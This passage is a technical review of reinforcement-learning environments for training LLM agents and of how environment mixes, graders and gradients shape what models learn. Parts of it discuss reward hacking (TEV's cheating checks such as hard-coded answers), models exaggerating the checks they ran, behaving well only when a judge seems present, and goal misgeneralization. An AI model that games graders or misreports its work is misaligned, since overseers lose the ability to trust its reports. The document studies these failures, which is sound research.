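Wang and colleagues also had their two inspecting models examine EnvScaler. One judged 57% of its tasks to be blocked, and the other 47%. Wang's team built a competing system, so an independent inspection would be stronger evidence. But EnvScaler's filter tests one tool call at a time, and tools that each work alone can still fail in the combination a task needs. Many tasks could therefore be blocked even if the filter's pass rate is high.

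Song and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in two stages, first by imitation of a larger model's rollouts in 140 of the applications and then by reinforcement learning in the other 51. Its score on the multi-turn part of BFCL rose from 28.9 to 37.0 after imitation and to 41.9 after reinforcement learning. On ACEBench-Agent, another test of tool use, the score rose from 60.0 to 71.7 and then to 72.5, so nearly all of that gain came from imitation.

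The gains did not extend to every kind of tool use. When Wang and colleagues tested EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter model on a wider selection of BFCL questions, it scored 36.8, below the 53.8 of the model it was trained from. On τ²-bench it scored 39.4, against 33.5 for Wang and colleagues' own model, and they suggest that EnvScaler's source tasks may overlap with that benchmark. Song and colleagues had found that training on the applications most similar to the BFCL test helped about as much as training on the least similar ones, but they did not run that check on τ²-bench, so it does not rule out an effect from overlap there.

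EnvScaler's applications lack the delays, network problems and typical errors of real systems, and they handle only text. A language model generated their business rules, which may not match how real companies work.

### Turning tool definitions into working servers

*ToolVerse* (Zhou, Yue and colleagues, 2026) collects tool definitions, which describe what a tool does and which inputs it needs, and has a language model write the missing software. The model cleans up the definitions, creates a small database and writes a function for each tool, along with unit tests. After repeated repairs, the team discards about 20% of the toolsets, mostly because they depend on outside services or live data that a simple database can't imitate. The remaining 422 environments, which contain 4,438 tools, therefore under-represent tools of this kind. Each simulated scenario also has only three to five records.

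To create long tasks, ToolVerse draws a graph of how the tools depend on one another. An arrow leads from one tool to another if the second needs the first one's output or makes sense only after it. For example, booking a hotel for an event requires the date and place that an event search returns. A program repeatedly picks tools with no unmet requirements, which unlocks the tools that depend on them. It then runs the chosen sequence with inputs from the database and from earlier results. A language model writes a user request that calls for this solution only after the solution exists.

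The system replays the solution to confirm that it works and lets a test model attempt the task up to eight times. It discards the task if no attempt earns full marks. This removes impossible tasks and some that are just too hard for the test model, but it keeps easy ones. The test model solves most of the accepted tasks often. If the model in training also solves them nearly every time, many groups of rollouts will contain only successes.

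The grader checks each conversation turn separately and awards 1 if the rollout includes every tool call in the stored solution, with the same inputs. Song and colleagues avoid this kind of grading because a task can have several valid solutions. Zhou and colleagues treat a departure from the stored solution as a mistake even when later steps succeed. Their formula also doesn't penalize extra calls, so a rollout that booked the right hotel but needlessly cancelled another reservation would still get a 1 for that turn.

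After training, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 28.9 to 37.5 on multi-turn BFCL and from 27.9 to 32.4 on τ²-bench. Ordinary GRPO in the same environments reached 35.3 and 30.1, so part of the gain came from a new way of assigning credit to individual turns. On ACEBench-Agent, the model's score rose from 46.5 to 61.7. Song and colleagues report a starting score of 60.0 for the same model, so the two groups must have run that test differently, and their gains are not comparable.

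### One task from seed to acceptance

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) builds the correct answer first and derives the task from it. In one task, the model gets six months of messy data from a retailer and must produce a clean sales database and two accurate accompanying files.

The process starts with a generator, a program that coding agents wrote and the researchers reviewed. It takes a size and a seed, a number that fixes all of its random choices. It creates a retailer with 30 customers and 48 transactions a month at the small size, or 480 customers and 960 transactions at the large size. This hidden world contains every record in its correct form. The generator checks that the records are consistent and selects which ones to damage later.

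Next, the generator maps the stages of the work and their order. The model must examine the sources, reconcile the transactions, standardise the descriptions of products and customers, load the data, check the totals and package the results. The generator then writes clean files and confirms that it can rebuild the hidden world exactly from them. After this check, it damages the files as planned, for example by duplicating some records and removing values from others. It uses only reversible kinds of damage, so the files still contain enough information to work out the answer. Finally, it produces the prompt and a set of hidden tests.

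The task must now pass eight automatic checks, some of which reject unsolvable tasks. Two separately written solver programs attempt the task, and the system rejects the task if their outputs differ, since a difference suggests the instructions are ambiguous. The reference solver must also get a perfect score.

Other checks reject tasks that a model could pass without doing the work. Fourteen attempts at cheating must all score zero. They include handing in nothing, copying the input and hard-coding the answer for one seed. A plausible but outdated answer must fail, and a correct answer must keep its grade when a program rewrites it in an equivalent form. The remaining checks require that:

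- the prompt and files don't reveal the answer
- six seeds produce six different worlds
- each part of the reward falls when the work it measures is damaged
- the progress score rises as the work advances and falls when finished work is undone
- the solvers and graders share no code

If the retail task passes all eight checks, it enters the collection. Generating and checking a task takes a median of 30 seconds of processor time and requires no calls to a language model.

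These are the most thorough checks in any of the four systems, but coding agents helped write both the solvers and the graders. A solver and a grader that share no code can still contain the same misunderstanding if similar models wrote both.

The finished collection has 1,170 environments in seven domains, including software engineering, security, data engineering and quantum computing. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B solved 3.2% of the tasks in one attempt each, and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 29% of its attempts on a sample of them. A program has solved every task, so a pass rate of zero means the task is too hard for the model rather than impossible.

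### Rewarding progress on long tasks

Such low pass rates give GRPO little training signal. If every task had a pass rate of 3.2%, about 46% of groups of 24 attempts would contain no successes. If pass rates varied across tasks with the same average, the share would be higher.

The hidden world offers a way around this, because it also contains the correct state after each stage. After every turn, a program compares the model's work with these states and computes a progress score Φ between 0 and 1. A stage earns no more credit than the stages it depends on. The reward for a rollout is:

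R = (1 if the model submits a correct answer, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × Φ at the end

A rollout that fails after most of the work (Φ = 0.8) earns 0.20, one that fails early (Φ = 0.2) earns 0.05, and a correct submission earns 1.25. In one group of eight rollouts on a retail task, two submitted an incomplete database, five ran out of space for text, and one finished the database but never submitted it. Pass-or-fail grading would have given all eight a zero, but the progress score ranked them.

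After training on the full collection, the 27-billion model improved on the computing and mathematics part of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks. The share of tasks it solved at least once in five tries rose from 17% to 28%, the same as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Judging by the scores, the test has 18 tasks, so the model went from solving three to solving five. On single attempts it reached 16%, against 28% for the two frontier models. Hu and colleagues had designed their generators around this benchmark's domains. They had not targeted Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the single-attempt score on 18 related tasks rose from 4% to 10%. On the 89 tasks of the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, it rose from 76.4% to 79.4%.

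The team also tested which part of the method helped, using a 9-billion-parameter model that averaged 0.25 before training. The full method raised its score to 0.29. With the same tasks but pass-or-fail rewards, the score stayed at 0.25. It was 0.23 with pass-or-fail rewards and tasks that a language model wrote from the prompt onwards, as in more conventional methods. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the progress reward, and the comparison gives little evidence about whether building tasks backwards helps by itself.

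Building tasks backwards also limits what they can cover. Hu and colleagues leave out live services, most work with images or sound, and open-ended requests to improve something. A model trained only on these tasks would practise finding a single correct answer and never have to decide what a good result looks like.

### Letting a language model play the environment

All of these methods need working software, whereas a simulated environment uses a language model to read each action and predict what the software would have returned. *Simia*, the system in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), gives the simulating model the history so far, descriptions of the tools and an example rollout. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), the same model also computes the reward, so a developer can run reinforcement learning without any real environment.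 Training this way gave better results on OfficeBench, a test of office work, than training in the real environment, possibly because the simulated responses were more consistent.

In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained models specifically to simulate environments. The models learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions in seven domains, including command lines, web search and Android phones. Language-model judges compare the simulated responses with recorded real ones, and fixed rules check some details.

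A simulator can also produce conditions that rarely occur in real environments. In one example, the developer specifies a computer with 2 GB of free disk space. When the agent installs a large program, the simulator must let the download finish, make the installation fail for lack of space, and show a full disk in response to later commands. Developers can also simulate systems that are private or in which a mistake would be irreversible. The Qwen team simulated about 4,000 environments and, in its own evaluation of its simulator, reports larger gains than from training in real environments alone.

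Other evidence suggests that general-purpose models are poor simulators when an action changes many records. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models on 400 tool calls, most of them from applications like EnvScaler's. Each model was given the complete current records and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's response and the new records. When nothing changed, at least 97% of the predicted records were right. When one or two items changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 got the records right only 22% of the time. With three to six changes, it got the records right only 8.5% of the time, although its response to the agent was right 76.5% of the time. An agent could therefore get a correct-looking confirmation while the simulator stored the wrong result, and a grader that inspected the records would score the rollout wrongly.

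The test has limits. The models answered without extended reasoning, and a prediction counted as wrong if any detail differed. Some details, such as the time on the clock, may not have been predictable at all. Liu and colleagues also found that a small model trained for the task predicted the records better than any of the seven, so training may fix the weakness.

A direct comparison favours generated software over simulation. Wang and colleagues trained models on the same tasks and tools twice, once with the software and once with GPT-5 simulating it. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9 on BFCL after training with the software and 52.5 after training with GPT-5, slightly below its untrained score. On τ²-bench the gap was much smaller, at 33.5 against 31.3. Simulation may suit tasks that mostly look things up better than tasks that change many records. That would fit both this comparison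 and the OfficeBench result, but no experiment has tested it. A simulator can also make up responses when an agent does something unlike anything in the simulator's training data. Some developers reduce this risk by limiting the simulator's output to a fixed format, such as a web page that a browser can display.

### What a faulty task teaches

People also write faulty tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that the makers of WebArena, τ²-bench and SWE-bench all had to revise these benchmarks because graders had misjudged some attempts. Such faults do more damage in training tasks than in tests, because they change the model instead of only distorting its score.

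Suppose three of eight rollouts repair a bug correctly, but the tests accept only one of them because they require a function name that the prompt doesn't include. Under GRPO, the accepted repair gets an advantage of +2.65, while the other two correct repairs get −0.38, the same as the five failed rollouts. Training makes the model more likely to use the required name and less likely to produce the two rejected repairs, even though they worked.

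An impossible task is harmless as long as every rollout scores zero, but partial credit changes this. Wang and colleagues use groups of 16 rollouts and give 0.1 for partial completion. If the judge scores one rollout on a blocked task as partly complete and the rest as zero, that rollout's advantage is +3.87. A full reward of 1 would give the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. The model then learns strongly from whatever the judge scored as progress on a task that could not be completed. Verdicts on the same rollout can also vary. When three language models each graded 100 rollouts five times, verdicts flipped at a rate of 9.2% for GPT-5.1 and 23.7% for an open Qwen model.

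### What developers disclose about their mixes

Research groups that publish their environments usually also describe how they used them in training. Larger developers give less detail. DeepSeek generated thousands of runnable environments for DeepSeek-V3.2 but, according to Wang and colleagues, released neither the environments nor the system that made them. The same is true of Alibaba's Tongyi team, which generated environments for imitation learning.

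| Mix | Environments and tasks | Domains | Order of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | 191 environments, about 7,000 tasks | Applications inferred from existing tool-use tasks | Imitation in 140 environments, then reinforcement learning in the other 51 |
| Agent World Model | 526 environments and 3,315 tasks, from a collection of 1,000 and 10,000 | Shopping, travel, finance, social media and others, with a cap on common categories | Reinforcement learning only |
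| ToolVerse | 422 environments, 2,987 items with 3.8 tasks each on average | Eight broad domains | Reinforcement learning only |
| TEV | 1,170 environments | 57% coding and systems, 23% mathematics and science, 21% machine learning | Reinforcement learning only; the 9-billion model used 264 of the easiest |
| Qwen-AgentWorld (the simulator) | Over 10 million recorded interactions | Seven, from command lines to Android | Further pre-training, imitation, then reinforcement learning, with separate data for each |
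| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Thousands of generated environments | General agent tasks | Generated environments not released |

All four research mixes combine their domains in one run instead of training a separate model for each. This makes it hard to trace a change in the model to any one domain.

The shares in the table are nominal, and TEV's published pass rates show how the effective shares can differ. The untrained 27-billion-parameter model passed about 4% of attempts in mathematics and science and 3% in the other two categories. With pass-or-fail rewards, a group of attempts without a success produces no training signal. If groups had 24 attempts and every task in a category had the same pass rate, 62% of the mathematics and science groups would contain at least one success, against 52% of the others. The effective share of mathematics and science would then rise from 23% to 26%, and that of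 coding and systems would fall from 57% to 54%. The progress reward brings the shares back towards their nominal values, because groups without a success also produce a signal. Changing the grader can therefore change the effective mix even when the tasks stay the same.

Closed laboratories generally withhold all of these figures. Hu and colleagues could compare their model's scores with those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, but could not compare the training environments. To work out the effective shares, outsiders would also need the reward rules, the group sizes and how pass rates changed during training.

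## Theory of how a mix shapes what is learned

A laboratory sets the nominal share of each environment, but the effective share leaves out every group whose rewards are all the same. This gives a simple relation, which Raj, Malik and colleagues state in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026):

effective share ∝ nominal share × fraction of groups with differing rewards

### A worked example

Suppose a mix of mathematics, coding and office tasks uses groups of eight rollouts and pass-or-fail rewards. If the rollouts are independent and every task in an environment has the same pass rate p, the fraction of that environment's groups with differing rewards is 1 − p⁸ − (1−p)⁸.

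| Environment | Nominal share | Pass rate | Groups with differing rewards | Product | Effective share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 50% | 0.95 | 33.7% | 0.168 | 34% |
| Coding | 30% | 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.298 | 60% |
| Office work | 20% | 0.02 | 14.9% | 0.030 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.496, so about half of all groups produce no signal. Dividing each product by that total gives the effective share. Coding gets twice its nominal share because the model passes about half of its coding attempts, while office work gets less than a third of its nominal share.

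The shares move as the model improves, even if the laboratory changes nothing. The later pass rates below are invented for illustration:

| Pass rates (mathematics, coding, office work) | Mathematics | Coding | Office work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.5, 0.02 | 34% | 60% | 6% |
| 0.99, 0.8, 0.2 | 8% | 55% | 37% |
| 0.995, 0.95, 0.5 | 6% | 32% | 62% |

Mathematics contributes less to training over time because nearly all its groups pass, while office work contributes more because its groups no longer all fail. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes the same shift from all-fail to all-pass groups within a single kind of training. A fixed mix can therefore train its skills one after another instead of together.

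Group size also affects the mix, and larger groups bring it closer to the one specified. With 64 rollouts per group, the starting shares would be 52%, 32% and 16%, much closer to the nominal ones.

The form of the reward also affects how training is divided among environments. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) analyses a reward that scores the quality of the reasoning, but only in rollouts with a correct answer. Such a reward can create differences within an all-pass group, but an all-fail group still gets only zeros. If every group with at least one success produced a signal, the starting shares would become 60%, 36% and 4%, so a bonus for good reasoning would shift training away from the hardest environment.

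### How far the share relation holds

When Bay and Yearick ran GRPO on 6,000 simulated prompts, the formula for silent groups, those that produce no signal, tracked the measured fraction of such groups almost perfectly. On real rollouts from Big-Math, its prediction was within two percentage points.

The assumption of one pass rate per environment is less realistic. An environment could average 50% because the model always passes half the tasks and always fails the other half, in which case it would produce no signal. To measure the actual effective shares, a developer has to log the groups that produce no signal. Raj and colleagues could not recover those groups from their records.

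Counting groups also ignores that evenly split groups cause larger updates. Accounting for this with Bay and Yearick's formula changes the starting shares from 34%, 60% and 6% to about 28%, 67% and 5%. *Harmony in Diversity* (2026) also points out that when the training formula averages over all tokens in a batch, a prompt's weight is its share of the tokens, so an environment with long rollouts counts for more than its share of prompts.

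Tasks also differ in the size of their gradients, for reasons that are not known. A task's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the expected reward fastest, and its length measures how strongly the task pushes the model. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) sampled tasks with equal probability and measured the gradient for each one. The squared length for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for harder mathematics, so the gradient was up to about 5.7 times as long. Yet arithmetic improved least in the second half of training. Differences in reward, advantage or text length did not explain the gap in gradient size. If the gradients from office tasks in the worked example were 5.7 times as long as those from mathematics, the 6% of groups from office tasks would push the model about as hard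 as the 34% from mathematics.

Developers can correct part of the distortion. *Multi-Task GRPO* (Ramesh, Ji and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often each task produces silent groups, then draws extra prompts from the tasks with many of them until the remaining groups match the intended shares. In the worked example, this would take about 313 groups for every 100 that produce a signal, compared with 202 without the correction, or 55% more rollouts. The method also includes a rule that gives weak tasks more weight. On nine sets of puzzles, its accuracy on the worst set ended 16 percentage points above ordinary GRPO and 6 above DAPO, which doesn't restore the intended shares. The sampler and the weighting rule were used together, so these gains don't show how much the sampler contributed.

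The share relation would predict learning poorly if skills improved in line with nominal shares despite large differences in effective shares. It could also fail because performance in an environment with no signal of its own may still improve through training on another.

### Gradient alignment and interference

Suppose that one update combines the gradients from environments A and B, g_A and g_B, with a small step size η. To a first approximation, the expected reward in A changes by:

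η × (|g_A|² + g_A · g_B)

The first term is what A would gain from its own gradient. The second is the effect of B, which is the dot product of the two gradients. A positive dot product means B's update also helps A, a negative one means it hinders A, and zero means it does neither. The dot product equals the lengths of the two gradients multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so researchers often report the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1.

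An environment with long gradients can harm one with shorter gradients even if the two are only mildly opposed. If g_A has length 1, g_B has length 3 and the cosine is −0.2, the dot product is −0.6 and A keeps only 40% of its gain. At a cosine of −0.4, the dot product is −1.2 and A gets worse, while B still improves.

Most cosines measured in language models are close to zero. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-weight model separately on mathematics, science, logic and code. The cosine between the total weight changes from any two runs averaged about 0.00001 under reinforcement learning, whereas under imitation its absolute value was typically 0.1 or more.

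Zhu and colleagues give a partial explanation. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so whatever all the rollouts share cancels out of the update, leaving only the contrast between better and worse attempts. Imitation has no such cancellation, so two tasks can conflict over features of the text unrelated to success.

Environments can affect one another even when the cosines are near zero. In the same experiments, training on mathematics alone raised the science score from 34.9% to 42.5%. A near-zero cosine is weak evidence that two tasks are independent, because unrelated directions in a space with very many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Changes to different weights can also strengthen the same behaviour.

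Near-zero cosines don't rule out harm either. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. The mathematics score was 66.49 after the mathematics stage and fell to 57.66 by the end. When they trained on all four domains together, the cosine between mathematics and question answering stayed near zero.

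They explain the drop by looking at what happens after many steps. If later training moves the weights by δ, the change in the loss on mathematics (a measure of error) is:

g · δ + ½ |δ|² κ

Here g is the gradient of that loss, and κ is the loss's average curvature along the move, or how sharply it bends upwards in that direction. At the end of the mathematics stage, the model has learned most of what it can from the tasks, so g is small. The first term can then be close to zero while the second is large. Ding and colleagues measured curvature four to seven times as high along selected parts of the question-answering update as along random directions.

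The conflict was also local. Training on mathematics and on question answering changed mostly different neurons (the network's small computing units), but the two tasks used many of the same neurons when the model answered. Among the neurons that both had changed, the updates tended to oppose each other in some early layers and agree in some later ones. For code and mathematics, the updates mostly agreed. Undoing 9.8% of the changes, chosen by these signs of conflict, recovered 57.4% of the mathematics accuracy lost to question answering. This result is stronger evidence than the cosines that the conflict is local, though it comes from a single small model.

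The dot product is also the same in both directions, so it can't capture the effect of training order. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports that a model trained on mathematics and then chat scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat-only model. With the order reversed, the loss on mathematics was 1.3 points. One possible reason is that training on mathematics tends to make the model's outputs less varied, which leaves fewer different attempts for chat training to compare.

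The interface can cause interference even when the tasks share the same logic. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026), training on a mixture instead of single environments lowered performance by 1.3% in text versions of the environments and by 10.7% in versions with images.

Gradient alignment is therefore useful for reasoning about one small update, but the cosine similarity between whole-model gradients does not reliably predict the outcome of a training run. Some developers still use alignment to choose what to train on next. The curriculum in *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) ranks domains by relative alignment because the absolute values are all small.

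### Shared sub-skills

Coding and office tasks may both require a model to plan, use tools, predict what an action will do and recover from errors. If the model uses the same internal mechanisms to recover from errors in both, practice in one should help in the other. This is the main argument for expecting skills to develop together under a varied mix.

Suppose a command fails in each of eight attempts at a coding task. In four attempts, the model repeats the command and fails the task. In the other four, it reads the error message, changes course and passes. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in the four passing attempts, including those in which the model responds to the error. An office task in which a form rejects a date could reward the same habit. But if the model recovers equally well in all eight attempts, or if recovery makes no difference to the result, the update doesn't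 specifically favour recovery.

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, argue that variety in an environment's rules (the available actions, their effects, what the model can observe and what feedback it gets) matters more than the number of tasks. Training on more tasks in one shop simulator teaches the model how that simulator works. If the rules keep changing, a fixed strategy stops working and the model has to find out how each new environment behaves. They count two programs with different code as the same environment if the model cannot tell them apart by acting in them.

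The argument assumes that learning a general method is easier than learning a separate strategy for each environment. A large model may have room for many separate strategies, and it can often tell which environment it is in from the list of tools in the prompt. If adding environments improved performance in all the training environments but not in a new one that needed the same sub-skill, the model would probably have learned separate strategies. A stronger test would measure the sub-skill directly, for example by asking the model to predict the result of an action before taking it.

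The same reasoning predicts that training in one environment will not improve every skill needed in another. Mathematics problems without tools give no practice in handling a failed command, so they should do little for that skill. Environments can also require opposite habits. For example, retrying is sensible when a search fails but dangerous when a payment may already have gone through.

Training a model on one skill may not improve another, even when the model uses the two together. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) compared the gradients from reasoning tokens and tool-use tokens within the same rollouts and found them nearly perpendicular. The paper concludes that combining these gradients forces a compromise that is worse for both skills. By the formula above, however, a small step along a perpendicular gradient doesn't harm the other skill. The measurement is therefore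 better evidence that practice in reasoning doesn't automatically improve tool use than that the two compete.

Knowing how to do a task is also different from knowing how to work through a particular harness. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) found that imitation training in one harness interfered with performance in others, but found no such pattern with GRPO. In some of the runs, the model had already learned several harnesses by imitation, so GRPO may only have preserved a skill it could not have created.

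### Reward coverage

A grader covers a behaviour if its score changes when the behaviour changes. In the login example, the unit tests don't cover whether the model's closing message describes the repair accurately. Training therefore doesn't directly reward accurate messages, so their accuracy can change as training proceeds.

Drift can be random or have a direction. Suppose four of eight attempts pass, which gives each pass an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. If two passing attempts and two failing ones leave out the closing message, their advantages cancel. If three passing attempts and one failing attempt leave it out, their advantages add up to +2, and the update tends to make the omission more common, even though no grader checked the message. Over many groups, chance associations between the omission and success tend to average out, while a lasting one keeps moving the behavior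 in the same direction. For instance, attempts without a message might pass more often because they are less likely to hit the length limit.

Graders in a mix may not all check for the same behaviours. Raj and colleagues propose this as an explanation for language drift in their multilingual model, since some graders accepted English or machine-readable answers instead of requiring an Indian language. They also found that using a judge that evaluates the whole answer does not necessarily preserve a behaviour. Such a judge can still score a longer answer above a short, exact one.

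A behaviour may survive training even if the mix does not cover it. Many training formulas penalise large departures from the starting model, and the updates in Zhu and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs were small. The behaviour may also rely on the same parts of the model as a rewarded one. To test the coverage argument, a researcher could train two models on the same tasks and add a term for the neglected behaviour to only one model's grader. If the behaviour changed by the same amount in both models, coverage would not be the cause.

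If the argument is right, a habit in a mixed run will persist where graders check it and weaken where they don't. A model could keep accurate records in office tasks where graders check them, while its unchecked reports on coding tasks become less reliable. Whether good record-keeping spreads from office tasks to coding tasks depends on how much of the model's internal computation the two share.

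### Underdetermination of dispositions

Graders reward what a model does, and several dispositions can lead to the same action. A model disposed to fix the user's problem and a model disposed only to pass the tests will behave alike whenever the tests are perfect. This ambiguity can exist even if every reward is correct, so it is a separate problem from flawed graders.

The standard example of goal misgeneralization comes from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to collect a coin at the end of each level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) calls the goals that fit everything an agent did in training the training-compatible set, which here included both reaching the coin and reaching the end. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong member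 of this set in a new situation. *CoinRun* (2023) formally defines it as an agent acting as if it were maximising a second reward, which leads to the same behaviour as the true reward in the training environments but not outside them.

A goal remains a candidate only if it fits every environment in the mix, so adding environments can rule goals out. One level with the coin somewhere other than the end would distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end, but a hundred more levels with the coin at the end would rule out neither.

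Such situations also have to be frequent enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents collected apples, avoided monsters and could pick up shields. An agent that trained mostly with monsters around kept preferring shields after the monsters were gone, although its training data contained enough information to tell the two goals apart. An agent whose training included periods without monsters learned to stop. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) finds that a training method can produce more of these situations by choosing ones with high regret, where the agent scores far below the best possible result. Choosing situations for low scores alone can fail, because no agent could do well in some of them.

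When the mix leaves several dispositions open, something else decides between them. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points to the built-in tendencies of the model and the training algorithm, which may favour a goal that is simpler or gives more frequent feedback. A language model also brings dispositions from its earlier training. Zhu and colleagues restate a theorem that, under certain conditions and with pass-or-fail rewards, training converges on the always-successful policy closest to the starting model. (They measure closeness by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities two models give to the same outputs.)

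Suppose a model starts with these results on the login task:

- 30% of attempts fix the bug and accurately describe which checks were run
- 10% fix the bug but exaggerate the checks
- 60% fail

If the grader ignores the description and the model can adjust each probability freely, the closest policy that always passes keeps the 3-to-1 ratio, giving accurate descriptions in 75% of attempts and exaggerating in 25%. Exaggeration becomes two and a half times as common, even though it never receives more reward than honesty. Real training may not preserve the ratio, because the more common behaviour is sampled and reinforced more often, which can increase its share further.

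An environment that checks the description could separate the two dispositions, but only if some groups of sampled responses contain both accurate and exaggerated descriptions. If the model exaggerated 25% of the time, about 90% of groups of eight would contain both. If it exaggerated 99.9% of the time, fewer than 1% would contain both, and the model would learn very little from the environment at first, however good the grader. Training the model to imitate accurate descriptions before reinforcement learning could help by making honest behaviour common enough to reward.

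If earlier training decides the open cases, two models with different starting habits should remain different after training on a mix that doesn't separate those habits. Adding environments that do separate them, with enough live groups, should bring the models closer together. If the models became alike without those environments, the reward or the algorithm would be a better explanation.

Variety is also limited because the rewards constrain a model only in situations that occurred during training. A model could learn to describe its checks accurately when the environment seems to include a judge and to exaggerate them elsewhere. Both behaviors are compatible with the rewards, so a broad mix could produce good conduct in every training environment without producing one general disposition.

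## Experiments that train on one domain and test on others

The most direct way to measure transfer is to train a model on one domain, such as mathematics, and compare its scores on other domains before and after. Researchers have done this mostly with models of 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters, on problems answered in a single response without tools. The results therefore apply more to reasoning problems than to the office and computer tasks that laboratories now buy.

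### Which domains gain from training elsewhere

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation and tables. In the simulation tasks, the model reads a short program and, without running it, predicts its output or works out which input produced a given output. The full collection, Guru, has 92,000 problems with checkable answers.

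For the transfer experiment, they drew 3,000 problems from each domain and trained two of Alibaba's open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, on one domain at a time. Both are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. Another run used all 18,000 problems together. The team tested each model every ten steps on 13 sets of tasks and kept the version with the best average score. This favours versions that do well outside the training domain, so transfer may look a little stronger than it was at the end of training.

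Performance on mathematics, code and science improved readily after training on other domains, but performance on logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the model trained on them directly. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Within a domain, gains were smaller on harder tests. In mathematics, scores rose much more on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, than on AIME 2024. In code, they rose much more on HumanEval and MBPP, which ask for short programs, than on LiveCodeBench.

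The combined run matched or beat each single-domain run on tests in that run's domain. It used the same 3,000 problems per domain, so it had six times as many problems in total. The result shows that one model can be trained on six domains with little interference, but not whether mixing domains is better for the same amount of training.

The difficulty of the training problems also affected transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on either unfiltered mathematics problems or a harder subset. Training on the harder problems gave a higher score on the AIME mathematics benchmark (21.7% against 15.8%) but a lower score on the HumanEval coding benchmark (73.1% against 82.3%). Filtering problems only to improve mathematics could therefore weaken a model's coding, even if the domains in the mix stay the same.

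Skills can also carry over between domains that look quite different. In *Reasoning Gym* (2025), a library of programs that generate reasoning problems, training a model on games improved its algebra performance by 21.8%.

### Mathematics, code and puzzles

A second 2025 study, *Can One Domain Help Others?* by Li, Pan and colleagues, found more conflict between domains. They used GRPO to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the base model and an "instruct" version that had already learned from example answers. The training data consisted of 10,000 competition-style mathematics problems, 12,000 coding problems and several sets of puzzles. The puzzles included Knights and Knaves, in which the model works out who is lying, and Zebra puzzles, in which it fills in a grid from clues. The table gives the models' scores in percent, omitting each model's score on the domain it trained on.

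| Model and training | MATH-500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and Knaves | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, before training | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Base, after mathematics | – | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Base, after code | 50.8 | – | – | 13.9 | 31.2 |
| Instruct, before training | 69.0 | 82.9 | 62.8 | 10.1 | 31.5 |
| Instruct, after mathematics | – | 78.1 | 53.6 | 25.0 | 29.7 |
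| Instruct, after code | 72.0 | – | – | 17.6 | 32.1 |

Training on mathematics lowered the average score on the two coding tests by about seven points in both models. Li and colleagues suggest that mathematics and coding require different kinds of reasoning. But both tests ask for short programs, and a general loss of coding ability would not explain why the base model's score rose by 12 points on HumanEval and fell by 26 on MBPP. The MBPP prompts contained three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts none, so the training may instead have changed how the model responds to examples.

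The loss in coding ability also depended on which mathematics problems the model practised. Training the base model on 10,000 rounds of Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target, lowered its HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%. Training it on both sets of mathematics problems together lowered the score only to 66.5%.

Training on mathematics improved puzzle performance on average, but the two models improved on different puzzles. Most of the base model's gain came from Zebra puzzles, on which it had started near zero. The instruct model got slightly worse at Zebra puzzles and better at Knights and Knaves.

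Training on code lowered the base model's MATH-500 score but raised the instruct model's. After examining the base model's responses, Li and colleagues suggest that the rigid structure of the coding data had made its format less flexible, so the grader often could not find the answer. Format may also explain why the base model's score on Zebra puzzles rose from 0.3% to 31.2%. The instruct model scored almost exactly 31.2% before training, so the base model may already have been able to solve many of the puzzles but failed to present its answers correctly.

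Training on puzzles also improved mathematics scores. After training on Knights and Knaves, the base model's score rose from 56.4% to 68.4% on MATH-500 and from 10% to 20% on AIME, though the AIME gain is only three more correct answers out of 30. Training on puzzles could also lower scores on other tasks. The instruct model's Countdown score fell from 24.4% to 2.5% after training on a set of logic-grid puzzles.

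### Choosing the domains that help the others

*Transferability for General Reasoning*, whose curriculum ranks domains by gradient alignment, compares how well training on each of the six Guru domains transfers to others, using a different set of science questions from Guru's. Two passes of training on 1,000 table problems raised simulation scores by 14.6 percentage points, while the same amount of training on mathematics raised them by 5.0. Mathematics was among the weakest sources overall, which fits one environment seller's impression that it transfers poorly.

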